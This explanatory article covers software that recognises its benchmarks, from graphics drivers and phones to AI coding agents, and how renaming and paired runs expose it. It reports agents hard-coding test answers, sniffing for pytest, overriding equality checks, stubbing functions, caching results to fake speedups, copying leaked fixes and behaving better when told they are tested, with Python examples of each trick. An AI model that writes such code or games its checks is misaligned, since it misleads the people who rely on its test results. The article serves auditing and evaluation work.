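# Detecting Code That Recognises Its Own Test: Lessons from Benchmark Cheating for Auditing Agent-Written Software

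## What it means for a program to recognise its test

A benchmark is a program, or a set of tasks, that people run to measure a product's speed or correctness. Its score is useful only if the product behaves the same way during the benchmark as it does the rest of the time. Makers of graphics drivers, phones and compilers have repeatedly built products that recognise a benchmark and handle it differently from other work. Software that AI models write now raises the same concern, because people judge it largely by whether it passes tests.

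In 2001, reviewers of graphics cards used the game Quake III Arena as a speed test. The driver for ATI's cards (the program that translates an application's instructions for the card) detected the game and lowered the quality of its textures to gain speed, as The Register's *Don't give a frag about ATI's Quake III driver tweaks* explained. When the website HardOCP changed every "Quake" in the game's program file to "Quack", the game ran about 15% slower on the same machine and ATI card, according to Neowin's *ATI drivers geared for Quake 3*.

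### A trigger and a changed behaviour

Special-casing is behaviour that an artifact shows only for one particular test or its inputs. An artifact is the finished thing under test, such as a driver, a phone's firmware or a program written by an AI. Special-casing requires a trigger, which is the feature by which the artifact recognises the test, and a resulting change in behaviour. ATI's driver used the game's name as its trigger and then used coarser textures. A driver that only logged the name of every program would not be special-casing, because its behaviour would not otherwise depend on the name.

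The possible triggers depend on what information the artifact receives. A graphics driver receives a program's name and its shaders, small programs that run on the graphics card and compute the position or colour of what it draws. A phone has each app's package name, which is its unique identifier. A compiler reads source code to translate it into instructions for a processor, so it can search that code for a passage from a known benchmark. An ordinary function receives only its inputs, but those can be enough, because a unit test (a short piece of code that calls one function and checks the answer) usually supplies the same inputs every time.

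The definition can be put in symbols. Let R(x, z) be the result when an artifact does the work x in the presence of a feature z, where z marks the test but has no bearing on the task. The result may be an output, a running time or the quality of a picture. An artifact without special-casing on z satisfies

R(x, z) = R(x, z′) for every x, z and z′.

If changing z alone changes the result, the artifact depends on something that should not matter. To check for this, the tester can use a paired run, which means doing the same work twice with only z changed and comparing the results. HardOCP's experiment was a paired run with the name as z. When the result is a speed, it varies somewhat between runs anyway, so the tester has to repeat each run and look for a difference larger than that variation.

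A clear difference between the results of a paired run is strong evidence of a trigger, although it does not establish what the maker intended. Equal results show only that this z is not a trigger by itself. The artifact may still respond to another feature or to a combination of features.

In *Is your software on dope?*, D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues (2017) built a formal theory of "doped" software on the same comparison. Doped software serves its manufacturer against the interest of its user, and one of their examples is a printer that rejects compatible ink cartridges of other brands. They treat a program S as a function of a parameter p (the cartridge) and an input i (the document). The program is clean if S(p)(i) = S(p′)(i) for all parameters of interest p and p′ and every standard input i, so changing from one compatible cartridge to another should not change the printed pages.

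This definition misses the Volkswagen cheating that prompted the paper. The company's engine software controlled exhaust properly only in or near the conditions of the laboratory test, so the trigger was the input values themselves. If the standard inputs are exactly the laboratory's values, the program behaves well on all of them and counts as clean. D'Argenio and colleagues therefore added a stronger requirement that when an input is within a set distance of a standard one, the two outputs must also be within a set distance of each other.

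They illustrate it with a toy engine whose throttle x runs from 0 to 2, with laboratory tests covering only values up to 1. The honest controller injects x² units of cleaning fluid, and the engine emits x³/(2x²) = x/2 units of nitrogen oxides. The doped controller does the same up to 1, but above 1 it injects only x units, so the engine emits x²/2. When the throttle moves from 1 to 2, emissions rise from 0.5 to 1 under the honest controller and from 0.5 to 2 under the doped one. With a permitted difference of 1, the honest program passes and the doped one fails.

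The stronger definition requires somebody to decide what counts as a standard input, how to measure distance and how much difference to tolerate. D'Argenio and colleagues call these choices part of a contract. The simpler formula also requires somebody to judge first that z is irrelevant to the task. That is easy to judge for a file name but much harder for an input value, because a correct program is supposed to respond to its inputs.

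### Where legitimate optimisation ends

A paired run can establish that an artifact behaves differently when tested, but not whether anyone should object. Organisations that publish benchmarks have set different limits on what is acceptable.

Rule 1.4 of the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation's (SPEC) run rules for its CPU 2017 benchmarks requires an optimisation to generate correct code, and to improve speed, for a class of programs larger than the benchmarks. The vendor must also recommend the optimisation for such a class, document it and support it. ServeTheHome reported in *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) that SPEC later invoked this rule against an optimisation in Intel's compiler that SPEC said had "narrow applicability".

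SPEC admits in the same rule that it is "sometimes hard to draw an exact line". In its rules for the new generation of benchmarks, released in May 2026, SPEC (2026) tries to draw the line more exactly. The rules ban the "benchmark special", a method tuned so narrowly to a SPEC benchmark that it does not reasonably apply to independently written real-world code. A method counts as a special if, among other things, it is triggered by SPEC-specific information such as a name, path or symbol. It counts as legitimate if it speeds up at least one independent piece of real-world code by more than 1.75%, based on the median of ten runs with the method on and off. That is a low bar, because one passage in one program is enough. A method can also meet both tests, since one concerns its trigger and the other its benefit. If a method meets both or neither, SPEC falls back on indicators that it calls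 subjective.

Futuremark, which created the graphics benchmark 3DMark, instead judged optimisations by the work done. Its *Audit Report* (2003), which accused Nvidia's drivers of cheating, called an optimisation legitimate when the rendered image is exactly what the developer intended. A card that skips part of the drawing has done less work than its competitors, so its score is not comparable with theirs. Four months later, Futuremark (2003) published stricter guidelines that also prohibited drivers from detecting 3DMark, directly or indirectly, unless Futuremark approved the detection to fix a hardware error.

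The main requirement in the *Benchmark Rules and Guidelines* of UL Solutions, which now publishes 3DMark, is that a device must run the benchmark "as if it were any other application". A manufacturer may overclock a phone only if the higher speed applies to all apps all of the time. It may not replace any of the requested work, even if the output would be identical. The rules make exceptions for known software conflicts and for features that devices generally enable by detecting the application, such as the use of several graphics chips. UL also permits optional performance modes that are off by default, as its *3DMark delisting of REDMAGIC 11 Pro phones* (2026) states.

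The Register, however, defended ATI on the grounds that tuning for a popular program serves the people who use it. Many players lower the texture quality of Quake III themselves to gain speed, and the publication found the loss hard to see without enlarging the picture to four times its size. It argued that buyers get the card and its driver together, so the driver's choices are part of the product's real performance, and that a single game was a poor way to judge a card anyway.

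This defence has considerable merit, because people do play Quake III and benefit when it runs faster. Even Futuremark allowed that optimisations for one program "may be acceptable for games". But the defence covers only the speed of that one game, and reviewers were using the result to judge the card. ATI had also kept quiet about trading image quality for speed until HardOCP exposed it, so buyers could not take the trade into account. With ATI's next driver, AnandTech's *Quake III Arena* found image quality identical to that of Nvidia's competing card and speed within 4% of it, which suggests that the trade was hardly necessary.

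A 2026 dispute shows how far the criteria can diverge. Intel's Binary Optimization Tool rewrites the instructions of finished programs to suit Intel's newer processors. In March, Intel listed twelve supported games and, as a "Proof of Concept", the processor benchmark Geekbench. Primate Labs, which makes Geekbench, reported in *Geekbench 6 and Intel's Binary Optimization Tool* (2026) that the tool raised some workload scores by up to 40% and overall scores by up to 8%.

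Primate Labs then investigated one of the workloads that gained most. Tom's Hardware's *Geekbench investigates up to 30% jump with Intel's iBOT* reported that the gain came from vectorising, a standard technique in which one instruction processes several numbers at once. Over 100 runs, the number of vector instructions rose from 1.25 billion to 18.3 billion. The tool identifies a program by its checksum, a short value computed from the file's contents, and it produced no gain on a newer version of Geekbench. The checksum match is a trigger and the vectorising is a changed behaviour, so this is special-casing by the definition above.

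Is it illegitimate? Geekbench belongs to neither SPEC nor UL, so their rules apply only by analogy.

- By Futuremark's original standard the tool passes, if Intel is right that the output stays the same, a claim that HotHardware's *Geekbench Warns Intel's New Optimization Tool Can Skew CPU Benchmark Results* relayed. By the stricter guidelines it fails, because it detects the benchmark.
- By SPEC's 2026 rules it would probably meet both tests. The checksum is a signature of a particular program, yet real games gain too: Intel reported average improvements of up to 12% on games that it added later. The decision would then rest on the subjective indicators.
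- UL's ban on replacing work counts against the tool even if the output is unchanged. Intel could answer that the tool is off by default and the user has to enable it.

HotHardware thought it a little unfair to mark such results as suspect, since owners of these processors have good reason to switch the tool on. Primate Labs went further in its next release, which detects the tool and marks the results as invalid, according to Tom's Hardware's *Geekbench 6.7 adds Intel BOT detection to spoof out 'unrealistic' CPU scores*. Primate Labs has the stronger argument, because people run Geekbench to predict the speed of other programs, and most of those are not on Intel's list.

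Futuremark's original standard is of little help for AI-written code, because a function that stores the expected answers returns the exact output its tests require. SPEC's question is easier to apply, as a requirement that the code work for a larger class of inputs than the tests cover. UL's question is also easier to apply, as a requirement that the code behave the same way whether or not a test is calling it.

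### An aware artifact and an aware author

In every case so far, the trigger is in the finished product. When an AI model writes the code, the model can also recognise the test earlier, before the product is finished. *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* (2026) defines a coding agent as a language-model-based system that not only generates code but also reads project files, runs programs and uses tools such as a command line. Such an agent may detect signs of a test while it works and write a different program as a result.

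Researchers use "evaluation awareness" to mean a model's response to cues that it is being evaluated. In software, the term can refer to either a program or the model that wrote it. An aware artifact is a program that contains a trigger. An aware author is a model that detects or suspects a test while writing a program, though the finished program may contain no trigger.

G(t, w) is the program that an agent produces for task t when its surroundings contain a cue w that suggests a test. The agent is aware, in the sense used here, if G(t, w) differs systematically from G(t, w′), the program it produces without the cue. The resulting program can still satisfy R(x, z) = R(x, z′) for every x and z. An auditor who has only that program can rename it, move it and vary its inputs without ever finding the dependence, because finding it requires a comparison with a program that the agent never wrote.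 The auditor has to run the agent again without the cue, and do so several times, since agents rarely write the same program twice.

The Register described the hardware equivalent when it said it would have sided with ATI's critics if the company had sent reviewers far better drivers than it gave the public. Neither driver would then need a trigger, and only someone who had both could tell the difference.

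Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) ran an experiment of this form in *Building to the Test*. They asked two commercial coding agents, one using Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5, to rebuild a data table for web pages as a library that other programmers could use in their own software. A suite of 222 tests checked the table's behaviour through a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library. In six runs the agents had no access to the tests. In twelve they could run the suite as they worked and see which tests failed, but could not see the tests' source code.

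Without the tests, the agents delivered real but incomplete libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of the 222 tests. With the tests available, eleven of the twelve runs passed 221 or 222. In the other run, the agent never ran the suite and built a genuine library that passed 161. But in seven of the twelve runs, at least one of four main functions, such as sorting or selecting rows, was missing from the library or unused, and the agent had written the behaviour directly into the demonstration page instead. One agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", where the harness is the program that runs the tests and records the score.

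An auditor could find the defect in one of these deliveries by trying to use the library, but could not tell from the delivery alone that the same agent tends to build a working library when it has no tests to run. Ma and colleagues could tell only because they had runs both with and without tests. They do not call the behaviour cheating, since the tests were fair and a correct library would have passed them all. Their sample is small, with three runs for each agent in each condition. Their agents also had access to the tests, so the experiment shows how that access affects the code, but not how a mere suspicion of being tested would affect it.

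Evidence on whether models suspect a test comes from research on the models themselves. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models with public weights. In all six, the classifier could distinguish evaluation prompts from prompts typical of ordinary use, scoring above 0.7 at the best layer (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A model can represent this difference without acting on it, but *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, which dealt mainly with safety-related tasks, reports that models sometimes change their behaviour when they detect a test, and that this can lead them to optimise for passing it.

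An agent's written reasoning may not reveal its suspicion that it is being tested, even though it revealed the plan to satisfy only the harness. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no stated awareness in most of the models it surveyed, and warns that monitoring a model's output will miss any awareness the model acts on without stating. A clean program and an innocent-looking record of how the agent wrote it therefore don't rule out that the agent was aware of the test.

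## The shortcuts that agents write into code

Suppose that a delivery company asks an agent for a function that prices a parcel. The charge is 4 plus 1.5 per kilogram, and a parcel above 30 kg costs another 10. A correct version in the programming language Python is short:

```python
def price(kg):
    cost = 4 + 1.5 * kg
    if kg > 30:
        cost += 10
    return cost
```

The company also supplies six tests, for parcels of 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 30 kg, with the correct prices of 5.5, 7, 11.5, 19, 34 and 49. These are visible tests, which the agent can read or run while it works. Hidden tests check the same task, but the agent never sees them. No visible test uses a parcel above 30 kg, so a program can pass all six without implementing the surcharge. It can also pass them without implementing most of the rest of the rule.

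### Why an agent writes to the test

An agent typically writes a version, runs the tests, reads the errors and revises until everything passes. A failed test usually reports both the value the program returned and the correct one, so the agent can collect the correct answers without working out the rule that produces them.

Training can also encourage these shortcuts. In the usual setup, described in *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026), developers take a real software project as it stood before a bug was fixed, give the model the bug report, and reward it if its code passes the tests written for the fix. This is reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward. It can therefore strengthen reward hacking, which means gaining a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in late 2025 that developers had begun to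 run into this problem as they relied more on reinforcement learning for software tasks.

The incentive is easy to calculate in one published case. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, trained a model to write kernels, which are small programs that carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics chip. A kernel that failed to compile or gave a wrong output earned nothing. A correct one earned

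σ(1 + s − 1.8), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

and s is its speed relative to code from a standard compiler. An honest kernel that runs at half the compiler's speed earns σ(−0.3), or about 0.43. A submission that merely passes the work to existing code of the compiler's speed earns σ(0.2), or about 0.55. Before this training, GPT-5's correct kernels ran at 0.73 times the compiler's speed on average, so by this formula alone the shortcut would have paid better than typical honest work. Tehrani and colleagues knew this and added checks that cut the reward to zero when they found such a submission.

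The evidence is mixed on whether a model that benefits from one loophole goes on to look for others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that some training environments accidentally rewarded guessing passwords and other credentials. The behaviour spread to environments that had not rewarded it, and Anthropic removed the environments that had from later training runs.

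EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that how far cheating spreads to new exploits depends on the model. EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable grader. Qwen 3 models learned to exploit these graders only very slowly through reinforcement learning, so the researchers then trained models directly on examples of 13 exploits and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B each found about 35% of them. When not asked, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%, which suggests that the two models differed more in their inclination to cheat than in their ability.

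### Three versions of the parcel function

Each of the following programs passes the company's six tests.

```python
# Version A
def price(kg):
    answers = {1: 5.5, 2: 7, 5: 11.5, 10: 19, 20: 34, 30: 49}
    return answers.get(kg, 0)

# Version B
import sys
def price(kg):
    if "pytest" in sys.modules:
        return 4 + 1.5 * kg + (10 if kg > 30 else 0)
    return 20

# Version C
def price(kg):
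    return 4 + 1.5 * kg
```

Version A stores the six answers in a table and returns 0 for any other weight. Version B checks whether pytest, a widely used Python test program, is loaded. If it is, the code prices every parcel correctly. Otherwise, it charges a flat 20. Version C applies the basic rate and omits the surcharge.

| Parcel | Correct price | A | B during a test | B in ordinary use | C |
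|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 kg | 11.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 20 | 11.5 |
| 12 kg | 22 | 0 | 22 | 20 | 22 |
| 40 kg | 74 | 0 | 74 | 20 | 64 |

Version A hard-codes its expected outputs. Its trigger is an input value, the weight, as in Volkswagen's engine software. Agents write such code. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) describes an agent that opens the file of test cases, finds the matching inputs and outputs, and returns those outputs instead of computing them. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark that gives models many openings to cheat, also found models hard-coding answers. The tests need not be in the agent's working folder. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) points out that the official suites for checking whether software conforms to a standard are public, so an agent could write their expected outputs into its code.

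Version B is an example of environment sniffing, in which code checks whether a test program is running it and behaves differently if so. In the notation of the previous section, x is the weight and z is the presence of pytest. Changing z alone changes the price of a 5 kg parcel from 11.5 to 20.

Version C applies one incomplete rule to every parcel and has no trigger. The code would be the same whether the agent forgot the surcharge or noticed that no test covers it and left it out to save effort.

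The difference may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the score is valid. NIST defines cheating in an evaluation by whether the solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood, and all three versions fail by that standard. Someone deciding whether to trust the same agent with the next job would want to know which kind of C they had, because an agent that skips whatever nobody checks will do it again. This ambiguity is common in practice. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that about a third of the passing solutions it audited violated a task requirement, whether through a trick or through an omission like this one.

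### Other ways to pass

Yao and colleagues' audit looks for five kinds of shortcut, of which hard-coded values and environment sniffing are two. A third is a branch keyed to the tested inputs:

```python
def price(kg):
    if kg in (1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 30):
        return 4 + 1.5 * kg
    return 20
```

This behaves much like version A, but it calculates the six prices instead of storing them. A reviewer who searches the code for 11.5 or 49 will find neither.

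Harness tampering is code that changes how the harness grades or times it instead of doing the task. In Python, the author of a new type of number can decide what "equal" means for it:

```python
class Price(float):
    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True

def price(kg):
    return Price(0)
```

Every parcel now costs nothing, yet any test that checks whether the price equals 11.5, or any other number, passes. A cruder method is to edit the tests. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* counts every such edit as reward hacking, even if the agent's answer is also correct, but does not count reading the test files. This distinction is sensible because programmers routinely read tests to find out what a program should do.

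The last of the five is a stub behind a working surface. A stub is a placeholder that looks like a finished function from outside but does little or none of its work. If the company also wanted to store each quotation, and a test checked only that the function reported success, this would pass:

```python
def save_quote(kg):
    # should write the price to the database
    return True
```

The coding agents that Ma and colleagues studied did something similar on a larger scale when they put a data table's behaviour into the demonstration page and left it out of the library. Yao and colleagues describe a task that involved saving compressed snapshots of a program's memory, where the tests checked that one compressed snapshot was smaller than another. The agent's code cut bytes off the end of the file until it was short enough, under the comment "Just force it to be strictly smaller". The result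 was no longer a valid compressed file, but the tests compared only the lengths.

The stub and the truncated file behave the same way for everyone, so neither is special-casing as the previous section defined it. A paired run that changes only the name of the test program would show no difference, because both would be equally broken each time.

### Shortcuts in code written for speed

When the task is to make a program faster, the agent has to satisfy a clock as well as a test of correctness. Suppose the company has a correct but slow function, `slow_prices`, which prices a whole list of parcels, and wants a faster replacement. Three shortcuts look like this:

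```python
# Calls the baseline
def fast_prices(weights):
    return slow_prices(weights)

# Computes a result and ignores it
def fast_prices(weights):
    mine = new_method(weights)
    return slow_prices(weights)

# Reuses a stored output
saved = {}
def fast_prices(weights):
    key = id(weights)     # where the list sits in memory
    if key not in saved:
        saved[key] = slow_prices(weights)
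    return saved[key]
```

The first two shortcuts return correct prices for every list but gain no speed. They make sense only where the task demands new code and the grader rewards any correct output. Tehrani and colleagues, whose formula creates this situation, found both among the kernels that their models wrote, along with four similar shortcuts. Some submissions copied the finished output of existing code without changing it. Others added zero to the data and multiplied it by one, so that they appeared to use a custom kernel. Others put the new code behind a condition that always sent the program to the old code, and some defined a kernel but never called it.

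The third shortcut is more damaging, because it produces a large but false speedup. A harness usually runs a program once to check its output and then many times to measure its speed. The third function does the slow work during the check, stores the answer, and returns it during the timing. Storing results is acceptable in ordinary software, but here it means the measured time doesn't show how long a new list would take. The function also returns the old prices if somebody changes the weights in the same list.

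In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) at the chip maker Nvidia set agents to speed up 235 kernel problems taken from real AI models, and repeatedly found such shortcuts. Some agents stored outputs under the memory address of the input, as in the example. Others returned an object that did its calculation only when the harness compared it with the right answer, so the timed runs did no calculation. Agents also replaced the function that reads the timer, or moved work to a background thread or a second queue on the chip, neither of which the timer covered.

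One of these cases resembles version C. The agent recorded a sequence of operations for the chip to replay, but the library that did the calculation ran outside the recording. The first pass filled in the correct output, and every timed replay was empty. Lin and colleagues list this as a particularly sophisticated exploit, though a programmer could produce the same fault by accident.

Lower precision is another borderline case. Several agents did 32-bit calculations in 16 bits, which is faster, and converted the results back to 32 bits. Lin and colleagues first treated this as an exploit. They later allowed it where the data types match and the output stays within tight error limits, because some problems don't need full precision.

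### How often current models do this

Rates of reward hacking depend heavily on how much opportunity to cheat a study gives the model. Lin and colleagues flagged 14.5% of their agents' submissions for reward hacking. An agent may submit many attempts at one problem, so the share of finished kernels that were fraudulent could differ.

Agents take shortcuts more often when honest work cannot succeed. Some evaluations use coding problems that no legitimate program can pass, so any pass is a hack. *IMPOSSIBLEBENCH* built such problems from existing benchmarks by making the tests contradict the instructions. On Anthropic's problems of this kind, Claude Opus 4.6 hacked 45.0% of the time, and 37.5% of the time when the prompt told it not to, according to *Section 4a*, an online summary of the company's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The rates for Mythos Preview were 37.5% and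 20.0%. These numbers are a poor estimate of how often the models take shortcuts on solvable tasks. They are more useful for comparing the two prompts, since the instruction reduced hacking in both models but did not eliminate it.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card reports that Mythos 5.1 successfully cheats in its training environments at or near the lowest rates of any recent model. When the coding environment leaks an answer, the model uses it without telling the user at about the same rate as earlier models, and significantly less often than Opus 5.

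The newest figures show that a model's cheating rate can depend on whether the prompt says it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports results for Anthropic's latest model on a set of honeypots, which are tasks with a deliberate opening to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average, nearly all of them in two environments, while Opus 5.5, the next best model, cheated in about 30%. On one of the honeypots where Fable 5.2 did cheat, adding a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the rate from 34% to 7%. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

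This is the comparison of G(t, w) with G(t, w′) from the previous section, with the added line as the cue w, and it finds an aware author. Unlike Ma and colleagues' experiment, it isolates the effect of knowing about a test, because the extra line doesn't help the agent with the task. A low rate on honeypots may therefore partly reflect the model's skill at recognising them. As a check, peralice gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary benchmark task with a known flaw and set a target that was hard to reach. The model did much of its work outside the function that the harness measured, and tuned its code to the particular test data. After a couple of days' work, peralice tentatively concluded that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. A single task is weak evidence for that, but the fall from 34% to 7% is large enough that the 10% average can't be taken as the rate in ordinary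 work.

### Shortcuts in the process

An agent can also cheat without leaving anything wrong in the code. Many benchmarks consist of real bugs from public projects, and their fixes have been on the internet for years. If an agent finds a fix and copies it, the code has no trigger and works on every input, so renaming the test or changing its inputs will not expose the copying. The score then no longer measures whether the agent could have fixed the bug itself.

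Cursor, which makes a code editor and its own coding models, measured how common this is on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of this type. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that the company had an AI auditor read the records of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. The auditor did not know which runs had passed. In 57% of the runs, the agent found the accepted fix or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it searched the project's stored history, which the benchmark had left in place, for the later change that fixed the bug. Altogether, the agent retrieved the answer in 63% of the successful runs.

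Cursor then removed the history and blocked the internet, except for sites that supply standard software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Opus 4.6, an older model, lost less than a point. GPT models' scores generally dropped less. On a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, GPT-5.5 at its highest listed setting lost 3.4 points, while Opus 4.8 lost 9.1. Cursor has an interest in the result because it sells a competing product and promotes its own private benchmark, but the largest drop it published on SWE-bench Pro was for its own model.

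If the 63% applies to the run that scored 87.1%, Opus retrieved the answers to about 55% of all the tasks, yet its score fell only 14 points without retrieval. It could apparently have solved roughly three-quarters of the tasks whose answers it retrieved anyway, by reasoning or by remembering the fix from its training data. The company Datacurve had earlier caught Opus 4.6 and 4.7 reading the fix from the project history in more than 12% of the runs it reviewed, according to ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026). Consistent with this, Opus 4.6's score barely fell when Cursor removed the history. Jain adds that the gaps depend on the prompt, and that telling the model to keep working without stopping increased its attempts to cheat. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later history from their environments, but Cursor used copies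 made before that change.

Gui tested whether agents still look for the answer when there is none to find. Gui ran eight models, from the DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi, MiMo and MiniMax families, three times on each of 20 difficult tasks from three large projects, including the Linux operating system. The models had no internet access, and no trace of the later fixes remained. Nearly all of the models tried to find the fix. They typically began honestly, but when they got stuck they searched the project's history, then the raw storage underneath it, and finally the rest of the disk. One DeepSeek model reasoned that it was in "a benchmark setup" and that the fix might still be somewhere in the copied files. No model searched for the fix on two of the easiest tasks, correcting an email address and adding a file-type label.

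Gui argues that the models learned this habit from training environments that leaked answers. That is plausible given what Anthropic found about password guessing, but the experiment covered only finished models, so it cannot establish where the habit came from.

Opus 4.8, Gui's baseline, made no such attempt on any of the 20 tasks, and Gui concludes that Anthropic has resolved the problem in its recent models. Cursor's figures for the same model cast doubt on this. The two studies used different tasks, prompts and tools, and Gui's agents could only read files and propose a plan, whereas Cursor's could edit code and search the web. A model that makes no such attempt in a sealed environment may still look up the answer when a web search would easily find it.

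Shortcuts in the process and in the code can also occur together. In one run that Jain describes, an agent got hold of the hidden test files and wrote the exact error message they required into its program. Only a record of the run would show how the agent got the message, but a test that expects a different message could expose the hardcoded one.

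## Running the same benchmark under another name

The simplest paired run gives a benchmark a new name and changes nothing else. If a graphics driver looks for "Quake", or a phone looks for "3DMark", it will treat the renamed copy like any other program. The tester works as follows:

1. Copy the benchmark and change the name in the copy, without touching the work that it does.
2. Run the original and the copy on the same machine with the same settings.
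3. Repeat both several times, alternating between them.
4. Compare the average results, and check that the gap is larger than the variation among runs of the same copy.

On a Windows computer, the first step may only require renaming a file. An Android phone identifies an app by a package name stored inside the app, so the tester has to take the app apart, edit the name and reassemble it, or get a renamed version from the benchmark's maker.

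Alternating between the original benchmark and the renamed copy matters because machines warm up. In *The Raw Benchmark Numbers*, the phone reviewer Frumusanu found that the ordinary scores of several Huawei phones depended strongly on temperature. If the original always ran first, on a cool phone, it could score higher even if no code recognised its name.

More repeats let the tester find smaller effects. Suppose each copy's scores have a standard deviation of 3%. The difference between two averages of n runs each then has a standard error of 3% × √(2/n), and a common rule is to take a gap seriously if it exceeds about twice that. The gap therefore has to exceed about 8.5% with one run of each copy, or about 4% with five.

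### Quack and Vintage

HardOCP made "Quack" by editing the contents of the game's program file rather than just renaming it, and the edit might have damaged the game and slowed it down. A commenter on Slashdot's *ATI Drivers Geared For Quake 3?* (2001) raised this possibility and wanted to see how the edited game ran on an Nvidia card. That would have been a useful control, because if Quack had lost 15% there too, the cause would have been the edit rather than ATI's driver.

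The pictures make that explanation unlikely. The Register acknowledged that the renamed game was slower on ATI's card but also sharper, and a damaged file would hardly improve the textures. After ATI restored the texture quality, Weinand, in *RADEON 8500*, greyed out the old driver's Quake III scores because they were not directly comparable with the new ones. Shimpi (2001) reports in *ATI's Radeon 8500* that ATI also said its other improvements for the Quake III engine now worked in every game built on it, including Wolfenstein. Such improvements should still work after a game is renamed, because they respond to work that many games have in common.

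In 2009, AMD told Futuremark that a new driver for Intel's integrated graphics targeted the benchmark 3DMark Vantage. The hardware site The Tech Report ran the benchmark under its real file name, "3DMarkVantage.exe", and again as "3DMarkVintage.exe". TechPowerUp's *Intel IGPs Use Murky Optimisations for 3DMark Vantage* (2009) reports that the system scored 2,931 under the real name and 2,132 under the false one, so the score was 37% higher under the real name.

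Under the benchmark's real name, the graphics score was 46% higher and the processor score nearly 10% lower than under another name, according to extracts that a forum user posted (MODEL3, in *Intel graphics drivers employ questionable 3DMark Vantage optimizations*). The driver was apparently handing some of the graphics work to the main processor. The logged processor load differed sharply between the two runs during the graphics tests, which supports this explanation.

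Intel replied that its driver lets the processor help "when a workload saturates" the graphics chip. But the benchmark put the same workload on the chip whether it was named Vantage or Vintage, and the processor helped only under the name Vantage. Renaming is an especially good way to test this kind of defence because it keeps the workload constant.

Intel had a better argument for special-casing the game Crysis Warhead, which was also on the driver's list of names. The Tech Report renamed the game too, to "Crisis", and found that it ran nearly 50% faster under its real name, so some players benefited from the special-casing. The practice was not a secret either. Another user in MODEL3's thread pointed out that Intel had published a list of the games and benchmarks that received this treatment as early as 2007.

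Even so, the boosted score was a bad guide for buyers. A competing AMD system scored 2,161 in Vantage, below Intel's 2,931, but ran Crysis Warhead at 30 frames per second, twice as fast as Intel's system did with its processor helping. Renaming the benchmark brought the two scores almost level, which corrected most of the error in the ranking, but the scores still did not predict AMD's lead in this game.

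Readers of the thread also proposed the reverse test, which gives an unlisted game the name of Crysis or 3DMark Vantage. If the game speeds up, the name alone triggers the behaviour. If it doesn't, the driver may also be checking something else, or the behaviour may not make that game faster.

### Phones that respond to a name

In 2013, Samsung's Galaxy Note 3 scored much better than an LG phone with the same chip. Ars Technica took the processor benchmark Geekbench 3 apart, renamed its package "Stealthbench 3" and put it back together, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung Accused of Manipulating Benchmarks Again*. The phone's special treatment of benchmarks turned out to raise its score by about 20%.

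Ars Technica also looked at the processor when it was idle. With Geekbench open, all four cores stayed on at 2.3 GHz, but with Stealthbench open, the phone switched three cores off and slowed the fourth to 300 MHz. This is in one respect better evidence than the score, because the gap is too large to be noise and neither app was doing any work, so the phone cannot have been responding to a heavy load.

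Samsung nevertheless said that the Note 3 maximises its frequencies "when running features that demand substantial performance", and denied trying to exaggerate benchmark results, as BGR's *Samsung* reported. Geekbench's developers added a detector to their benchmark and analysed thousands of uploaded reports. Geekbench's *Combatting benchmark boosting* (2014) lists five Samsung and five Sony devices that boosted their scores under Android 4.3. Samsung removed the boost in Android 4.4.

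Huawei's phones showed a much larger effect in 2018. In *Huawei & Honor's Recent Benchmarking Behaviour*, Frumusanu and Cutress (2018) tested the Honor Play, a phone from Huawei's sister brand, with the public version of a graphics benchmark and a version that the benchmark's developer had disguised so the phone couldn't recognise it. The phone rendered 66.5 frames per second in the disguised version and 127.4 in the public one. Its power consumption also nearly doubled, from 4.39 to 8.57 watts, so it rendered slightly fewer frames per unit of energy when boosted.

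According to Frumusanu, the boost lifted the limits that normally slow the chip down as it gets hot. It also hid differences between products. Three phones with the same chip scored almost identically in the public benchmarks but differed considerably in the undetectable versions, because some had better cooling.

UL (2018) ran its own comparison on three Huawei and Honor models and found scores up to 47% higher in the public 3DMark app than in a private version with identical tests. It concluded that the phones were recognising the app by name "rather than adapting to the type of work".

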